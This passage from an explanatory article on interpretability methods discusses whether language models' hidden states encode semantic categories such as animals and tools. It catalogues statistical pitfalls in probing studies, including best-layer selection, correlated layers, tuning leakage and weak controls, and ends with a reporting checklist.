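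They then repeated the comparison between semantic and arbitrary groups with pictures. When they swapped images within a category, so that "cardinal" went with pictures of eagles, the model still generalised to "bird". But performance on the broader categories fell to chance when they paired the bird names with unrelated images, such as "parrot" with a bandage. A rule such as "every parrot is a bird" would have worked with any images. The category learned from text seems to carry over only if the images within it also resemble one another.

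Xu and colleagues also included an untrained language model. It learned to recognise the specific categories in new images almost as well as the trained model did, so success on categories used in training is not evidence of knowledge gained from text.

Their test applies existing word knowledge to images. In a September study, *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence*, Studdiford and Misra (2026) instead used images to teach new words. They added two tokens, here called "wug" and "wugs", to the 2B and 4B versions of Qwen3-VL, which accepts both images and text. The captions were identical apart from the new token, as in "Look at the wug" and "Look at the wugs". Only the pictures, of one creature or two, showed which word was plural. The researchers trained the new tokens' vectors and froze the rest of the model. The model had no access to the tokens' spelling, so it could not use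 a final "-s" to identify the plural.

They then tested whether the model preferred the grammatical sentence in 2,800 pairs such as "The tiny wugs jump" and "The tiny wugs jumps". The sentences had up to three nouns of the opposite number before the verb. Guessing gives 50%. The 2B model averaged 74.4% over 50 training runs, compared with 67.4% with pictures of another creature and 69.5% with plain blobs. The new words' vectors also moved towards those of real singular and plural nouns, and they moved further than when the model learned the words from sentences that revealed their number.

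The new words had never appeared with "is", "are" or any other textual sign of number, so their own co-occurrence statistics can't explain the result, but those of other words still could. Qwen3-VL was trained on many pictures of several animals with plural captions, so it probably assigns a high probability to a plural noun after "Look at the" when a picture shows two creatures. Training it to predict "wugs" there would push the vector for "wugs" towards those of plural nouns. Because the model uses the same vector to read a word and to predict it, this could also lead it to produce the right verb forms. Studdiford and Misra accept that the model learned grammatical number mainly from co-occurrence, but argue that it can apply what it learned to words that never appeared with signs of number.

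The same design would work for animals and tools. A researcher could introduce new words through identical captions paired with pictures of unfamiliar animals or tools, then test whether the words' hidden states fall on the correct side of a boundary trained on known words.

### Is distributional structure a kind of meaning?

Even if co-occurrence explained the entire advantage of animals over arbitrary groups, researchers would still disagree about whether the hidden states encode meaning. One tradition holds that a word's meaning consists largely of its relations to other words. The linguist J. R. Firth wrote in 1957 that "you shall know a word by the company it keeps". Xu and colleagues describe a recent version of this view, shared by Piantadosi and Hill and by Mollo and Millière. In this version, a language model's representation of a word gets its meaning from its relations to the model's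 other representations.

On this view, Nava and Wyart have explained how a model acquires the category of animals, and their result doesn't show that the model lacks that category. Matching the arbitrary groups on co-occurrence would then be a mistake, because it would remove part of what the researcher wants to measure. The experiments with images give this view some support, because relations learned from text helped to sort things that the language model had never seen.

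Others want evidence that a representation is about something outside the text. Barenholtz argues that a probe can recover where cities are from the regional vocabulary around their names, even if the model has nothing like a map. The paired test is particularly weak here because it scores how items are divided into groups, not what the groups are called. Swapping the names "animals" and "tools" leaves every score the same, so the test can't show which group the model represents as living things.

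Meaning also has to support inference. Someone who learns that a wug is an animal can conclude that it breathes. They also know that a saddle doesn't breathe, even though "saddle" and "horse" share many contexts. Counts of how often two words occur together are a poor basis for such conclusions because they are symmetric. "Dog" occurs near "animal" as often as "animal" occurs near "dog", even though a dog is a kind of animal and an animal isn't a kind of dog. Text does contain one-way clues, like the phrase "animals such as dogs", and a language model can learn from them. A defender of distributional meaning can therefore count inference as one more pattern in text.

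People who define representation by use, as the philosopher Jacqueline Harding does, would count a category derived entirely from co-occurrence as a representation, provided the model relied on it. They care less about where the grouping came from than about what happens to the model's answers when a researcher changes the grouping.

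## Which mistakes make a weak effect look like abstraction?

Suppose a paper reports 54% probe accuracy for semantic groups and 50% for arbitrary groups, with p below 0.001, and concludes that the model has abstract categories. Several common mistakes could produce this result. The study uses ten categories of ten words, with 20 sentences per word. The researchers train a linear probe for each of the 45 category pairs at each of 32 layers, test it on held-out words, and average the accuracy over pairs.

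The p-value of 0.0003 comes from treating 2,000 test tokens as independent coin tosses, which puts 54% at 3.6 standard errors above 50%. But each word appears 20 times among the tokens, so the tokens are not independent. The calculation also leaves out how much arbitrary groupings differ from one another.

### Drawing a single random grouping

Some arbitrary groupings score well by luck, so comparing the semantic grouping with only one of them can mislead. Suppose the scores of arbitrary groupings follow a bell curve around 50% with a standard deviation of 4 points. A semantic grouping that scores 54% will then beat a single random grouping 84% of the time. But 16% of arbitrary groupings do at least as well, so the permutation p-value is 0.16.

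Comparing the semantic groups with a single arbitrary grouping can't give strong evidence, however high the semantic groups score. If the semantic labels meant nothing, they would still score higher than that one grouping half the time. With Phipson and Smyth's formula, the p-value from one draw is at least 1/2.

Even a wide gap can be unconvincing if scores for the arbitrary groups vary a lot. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) includes a probe that distinguishes Alzheimer's disease from frontotemporal dementia using a model's representations of brain recordings. The probe scored 0.670, against an average of 0.517 with shuffled labels. But the shuffled scores had a standard deviation of 0.106, and the p-value was 0.099, which corresponds to nine of 100 shuffles scoring at least as high as the real labels.

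### Choosing the best layer afterwards

If researchers test all 32 layers and report only the best one, they need to correct the p-value for that choice. If the layers were independent and there were no real effect, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95³², or about 81%.

Choosing the best layer also raises the score. If scores for arbitrary groupings have a standard deviation of 4 points, the best of 32 independent layers averages about 58%. The invented score of 54% would then be a poor result, because 99.6% of arbitrary groupings would reach it in at least one layer. Real layers are correlated, so the correct p-value is between 0.16 and 0.996.

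The remedy is to take the maximum over layers within every permutation:

1. Shuffle the labels once and use the same shuffled labels at all 32 layers.
2. Score every layer and keep only the highest score.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times.
4. Compare the best layer for the real labels with these 1,000 maxima.

Using the same shuffle at every layer preserves the correlation between layers, which removes the need to estimate it. To be significant at the 5% level, the best layer would need about 62% if the layers were independent and 57% if they were perfectly correlated.

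*Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) applied this test to a much larger search. The study tested whether Mistral-7B represents two demographic groups, such as Democrats aged 18 to 29, as similar when their members give similar answers in real surveys. It covered 169 groups and measured the match by rank correlation at 1,089 places in the model, including 1,024 attention heads (the parallel parts of the attention steps). With shuffled groups, the 95th percentile of the best head's correlation was between 0.34 and 0.46, depending on the type of group. A correlation of 0.4 could be impressive at a head chosen in advance, but it might be noise if that head was picked as the best of 1,024.

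The real maxima passed the test for all six types of group, but they still overstated the effect. When Robbani chose the head on some of the data and scored it on the rest, the correlation for groups defined by age and party fell from 0.74 to about 0.6. For race and religion, it fell from 0.45 to between 0.21 and 0.32.

Choosing the layer on separate data also works for word lists. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) picks one of 32 layers using only the training data, so the choice can't inflate the test scores. The correction can be small when there are plenty of data and few layers. *Character Information in Language Models* (Acharya, Rimal and colleagues, 2026) probed 12 layers for facts about a word's spelling, with 800 examples per task. Choosing the layer on the test data would have raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.9 points, though 1.9 points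 is nearly half of a 4-point advantage.

### Counting layers and models as replications

The researchers might average all 32 layers instead of picking one, and get 54%. If they treat the layers as independent, the standard error is 4 / √32 = 0.71 points. The result is then 5.7 standard errors above 50%, which would also give a p-value below 0.001.

But each layer's hidden state is the previous one plus whatever that layer adds, so neighbouring layers share most of their content. If the scores of any two layers correlate at 0.8, the variance of the 32-layer average is (1 + 31 × 0.8) / 32 = 0.81 times that of a single layer, so all 32 layers provide about as much information as 1.2 independent ones. The standard error is then 3.6 points, and the result is only 1.1 standard errors above 50%.

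A cluster-based permutation test tests a run of neighbouring layers as a whole by measuring how often shuffled data produce a run as strong. *Late Transformer Layers Recode Syntax Canonically* (2026) uses one to find the layers that distinguish two Greek word orders.

Models can be related too. Acharya and colleagues tested 16 models from seven families and warn that the 16 are not independent draws. They therefore also checked their trends within families and computed intervals by resampling whole families. If the invented result appeared in four sizes of Qwen3, it would have much weaker support than if it appeared in four unrelated models.

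### Tuning the probe only for the real labels

Suppose the researchers try ten probe settings on the real labels and keep the best test score, but run the arbitrary groups with a single default setting. If chance variation gives each score a standard deviation of about 2 points, independently across settings, the best of ten will be 3.1 points above the mean on average, which would account for most of the 4-point advantage.

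Probe settings can also affect accuracy on the control task much more than on the real task. When Hewitt and Liang limited their linear part-of-speech probe to ten combinations of the hidden state's coordinates, accuracy on real tags barely changed, but accuracy on random tags fell from 71.2% to 64.0%. If they had used the original probe for the real tags and the limited one for the random tags, selectivity (real-tag accuracy minus random-tag accuracy) would have risen by 7.2 points without any change in the hidden states.

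Researchers sometimes save time by tuning on the real labels but not on the shuffled ones. In *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026), which predicts brain responses from language-model representations, the researchers used the real labels to choose the strength of regularisation, which limits how large the weights can grow. They then reused that strength for every shuffle. It may suit the shuffled data badly, which would lower the shuffled scores and make the p-values too small. *Interpretable machine learning predicts Parkinson's disease severity* (2026) repeats the entire tuning procedure for each of 200 shuffles, which is slower but safer.

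The largest errors come from selecting features before splitting the data. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) demonstrates this on 60 cases with random labels and unrelated predictors. Choosing the most promising predictors from all the cases, then cross-validating only the classifier, gave 93.3% accuracy. Repeating the selection inside each training set gave 51.7%.

The equivalent mistake with hidden states would be to use the whole word list to pick the 50 coordinates out of 4,096 that best separate animals from tools, and only then hold out words for testing. If the arbitrary groups were tested on those same coordinates, their accuracy would stay near 50%, and the leak from the held-out words would look like a huge semantic advantage. If the researchers instead repeated the selection for every arbitrary grouping, those groupings would also score far above 50%, which would reveal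 the mistake.

### Comparing significance instead of scores

Testing each score separately against 50% can also lead to the unsupported conclusion that the semantic groups do better than the arbitrary ones. Suppose both scores have a standard error of 1.8 points. The semantic groups' 54% differs significantly from 50% (p = 0.03) and the arbitrary groups' 50% does not, but neither test compares the two scores with each other.

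That conclusion needs a test of the difference. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the difference has a standard error of √(1.8² + 1.8²) = 2.5 points. The gap of 4 points is then 1.6 standard errors from zero, so p = 0.12. The paired test avoids the problem by first subtracting one score from the other for each word. Researchers can make the same mistake when they compare layers. If p is 0.06 at layer 10 and 0.04 at layer 20, they haven't shown that the advantage grew between the two.

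This error is common. In *Claims of sex-dependent effects in the behavioral and brain sciences*, Olivier, Brown and colleagues (2026) examined 200 articles with titles claiming that an effect differed between males and females. In 111 of them, the researchers had tested each sex separately and inferred a difference because one result was significant and the other was not. In only 48 had they compared the sexes directly and found support for the claim. In another 18, they had compared the sexes directly and found no significant difference, but still claimed one in the title.

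The same error also occurs outside research on sex differences. *Reporting and misreporting of sex differences in the biological sciences* cites an earlier review of 520 neuroscience articles, which found it in about half of the articles whose design allowed it.

### Letting one category carry the average

The invented average of 54% could also be due to a single category. As in the earlier case where only the animals held together, the nine pairs that include animals might score 70% and the other 36 only 50%. The researchers could have found this by recomputing the average ten times, leaving out a different category each time.

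Averages can also hide strong results. When Robbani pooled all six types of demographic group, the correlation with the survey answers was about 0.17. Within types, it was about 0.50 for age, party, education and income, but 0.07 for race and religion.

### Using a control that answers another question

A well-made control can still test the wrong alternative. The invented paper could have any of the matching faults described earlier, such as unequal group sizes, near-copies across the train-test split or crossed groups that score below chance. But the most basic mismatch is a control that randomises the hidden states when the claim is about the labels.

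In *Do BERT Embeddings Encode Narrative Dimensions?*, Bei, Chun and colleagues (2026) labelled 5,088 tokens from the first five chapters of *Pride and Prejudice* as time, space, causality, character or "others". A linear probe on BERT's hidden states classified 94% of the test tokens correctly. For the control, they kept the labels but replaced every hidden state with a random vector of similar variance, and accuracy fell to 47%. They concluded that BERT encodes meaningful narrative information.

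Random vectors contain no information about the words, so this control tests whether BERT's hidden states carry any information that helps to predict the labels. Recognising words would be enough to beat this control. "She" and "he" usually refer to characters, and because the researchers split the data by token, the same words could appear in both training and test sets. Hewitt and Liang's control, which randomises the labels instead of the hidden states, would have tested whether word recognition explains the result.

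Grammar is another possible explanation. About 60% of the character tokens were pronouns, and Bei and colleagues acknowledge that their labelling rules tied the categories to parts of speech. They leave a baseline that uses only parts of speech to future work.

The control probe's 47% is also a weak baseline, since answering "others" every time would have scored 70%. The researchers weighted the rare categories heavily in training, which pushed the control probe away from that answer. They drew the random vectors only once, but the gap is so large that more draws would hardly change the conclusion.

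Most of the probe's accuracy came from two categories, "character" and "others", which made up 93% of the tokens. The probe could have got every token of time, space and causality wrong and still scored about 90%. Causality had only 25 tokens, from seven words, mainly "for" and "therefore". The probe found six of the eight causality tokens in the test set, which is weak evidence about causality in stories. When the researchers clustered the hidden states without using the labels, the clusters' agreement with their categories was 0.081, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match.

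An apparent signal can disappear under a stricter baseline. Acharya and colleagues compared prompts that asked for a word's last letter with prompts that merely mentioned the word. When the baseline was always guessing the most common answer, part of the signal seemed to remain in the prompts that didn't ask for the letter. The share that remained fell to −0.01, effectively zero, when the baseline was the best prediction from surface facts such as the word's length and which letters it contains.

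Two reasonable controls can also disagree. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, gave models a hint that named a wrong answer, then studied whether their later explanations drew on it. In the strongest case, changing the hidden states along a direction fitted to the hint had a larger effect than changing them along a random direction with matched geometry. But a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled hint labels produced 61% to 76% of that effect. Comparing the fitted direction with a random one tests whether it is special, but testing whether the hint is the reason requires the scrambled labels.

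*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a similar warning about untrained models. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain and found apparently significant responses to photographs of people, because they did not correct for the number of tests. The paper reports a search of a BERT with random weights for information about whether film reviews were positive or negative. Some combinations of layer and principal component had p-values below 0.05, but they would probably not remain significant after a correction for multiple tests. Effects that are large compared with chance but not compared with a random network are harder to catch, because finding them requires running the random network.

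### Combining several controls

Each control rules out a different explanation, so a convincing study usually needs more than one. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, studied directions in hidden states that seem to show whether a model's answer is correct. Models usually judge their correct answers to be correct, so such a direction might reflect that judgement instead. Lu therefore tested four models on correct answers that they rejected and wrong answers that they endorsed.

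Lu estimated a direction for each property on maths questions and tested it on questions about film actors, then did the reverse. That gave eight transfers, two per model. The self-judgement direction scored 0.572 to 0.928, where guessing gives 0.5. The correctness direction scored only 0.167 to 0.441. The main result is the difference between the two scores, which Lu checked against several alternative explanations:

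| Possible explanation | Control | Difference across the eight transfers |
|---|---|---|
| – | Main analysis | 0.138 to 0.761 |
| The method gives a difference for any labels | 100 label shuffles | Averages within 0.009 of zero |
| Any direction would do | 100 random directions | Averages within 0.006 of zero |
| The texts differ in length | Match on number of tokens | 0.198 to 0.772 |
| The model finds some answers more likely | Remove what likelihood and length predict | 0.180 to 0.751 |
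| The questions differ | Fit directions to pairs of answers to the same question | 0.130 to 0.748 |

The result held under every control, but correcting for likelihood and length reduced OLMo-3-7B's difference from films to maths from 0.334 to 0.180. Those two properties may therefore account for almost half of the difference, which the shuffles could not have shown. However, matching for length discarded up to 82% of the responses.

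Lu also avoided two of the earlier mistakes. For the main tests, Lu averaged the layers from 40% to 80% of the way up each network instead of using the best layer. The difference was positive in 255 of 280 combinations of layer and transfer, but Lu treats that count as descriptive because neighbouring layers are not independent.

A probe can carry over to new cases without detecting the distinction it was meant to capture. In the study, a direction fitted only to correct and incorrect answers carried over to the other kind of question, but in all eight transfers it followed the model's judgement rather than correctness when the two conflicted. A probe for animals and tools could likewise carry over because it detects something that usually goes with the distinction, such as whether a thing can move by itself.

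### Reading a small p-value as a large effect

A p-value depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the effect. Suppose the gain from semantic grouping varies between words with a standard deviation of 20 points. An average gain of 4 points then reaches p = 0.001 with about 270 independent words, and an average gain of only 0.7 points reaches it with 10,000.

All 16 of Lu's comparisons with label shuffles and random directions gave p = 0.010, the lowest value possible with 100 draws. The measured differences ranged from 0.138 to 0.761, so the p-values can't be used to distinguish the weakest result from the strongest.

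Even if the invented 54% were free of every mistake above, the effect would be small. If the animals and tools each follow a bell curve of the same width along the probe's direction, 54% accuracy on new words means that the centres of the curves are only 0.2 standard deviations apart and the curves overlap by 92%. Calling the categories abstract would also require evidence that the same boundary works in new conditions, which the study did not test.

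### A reporting checklist

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that papers always state their controls, their uncertainty and the scope of their claims. The entries below would cover most of these for a comparison of semantic and arbitrary groups. The right-hand column shows them for the invented study, again with invented numbers.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Raw scores | Semantic 54%, arbitrary 50% on average, both on held-out words |
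| Spread of arbitrary scores | Standard deviation of 4 points over 1,000 shuffles, 159 of which scored at least 54% (p = 0.16) |
| Semantic advantage with an interval | 4 points (95% interval −4 to 12) |
| Number of categories and words | 10 categories of 10 words, with 20 sentences per word |
| Result for each category | Pairs with animals 70%, all other pairs 50% |
| Layers tested and how the layer was chosen | Best of 32 (p = 0.71 against the best layer in each shuffle) |
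| Tuning | The same search over ten settings for the real labels and every shuffle |
| What each control tests | Shuffled labels test for any link between the categories and the hidden states, including word frequency |
| Scope | New words in the same kinds of sentences, in one model |
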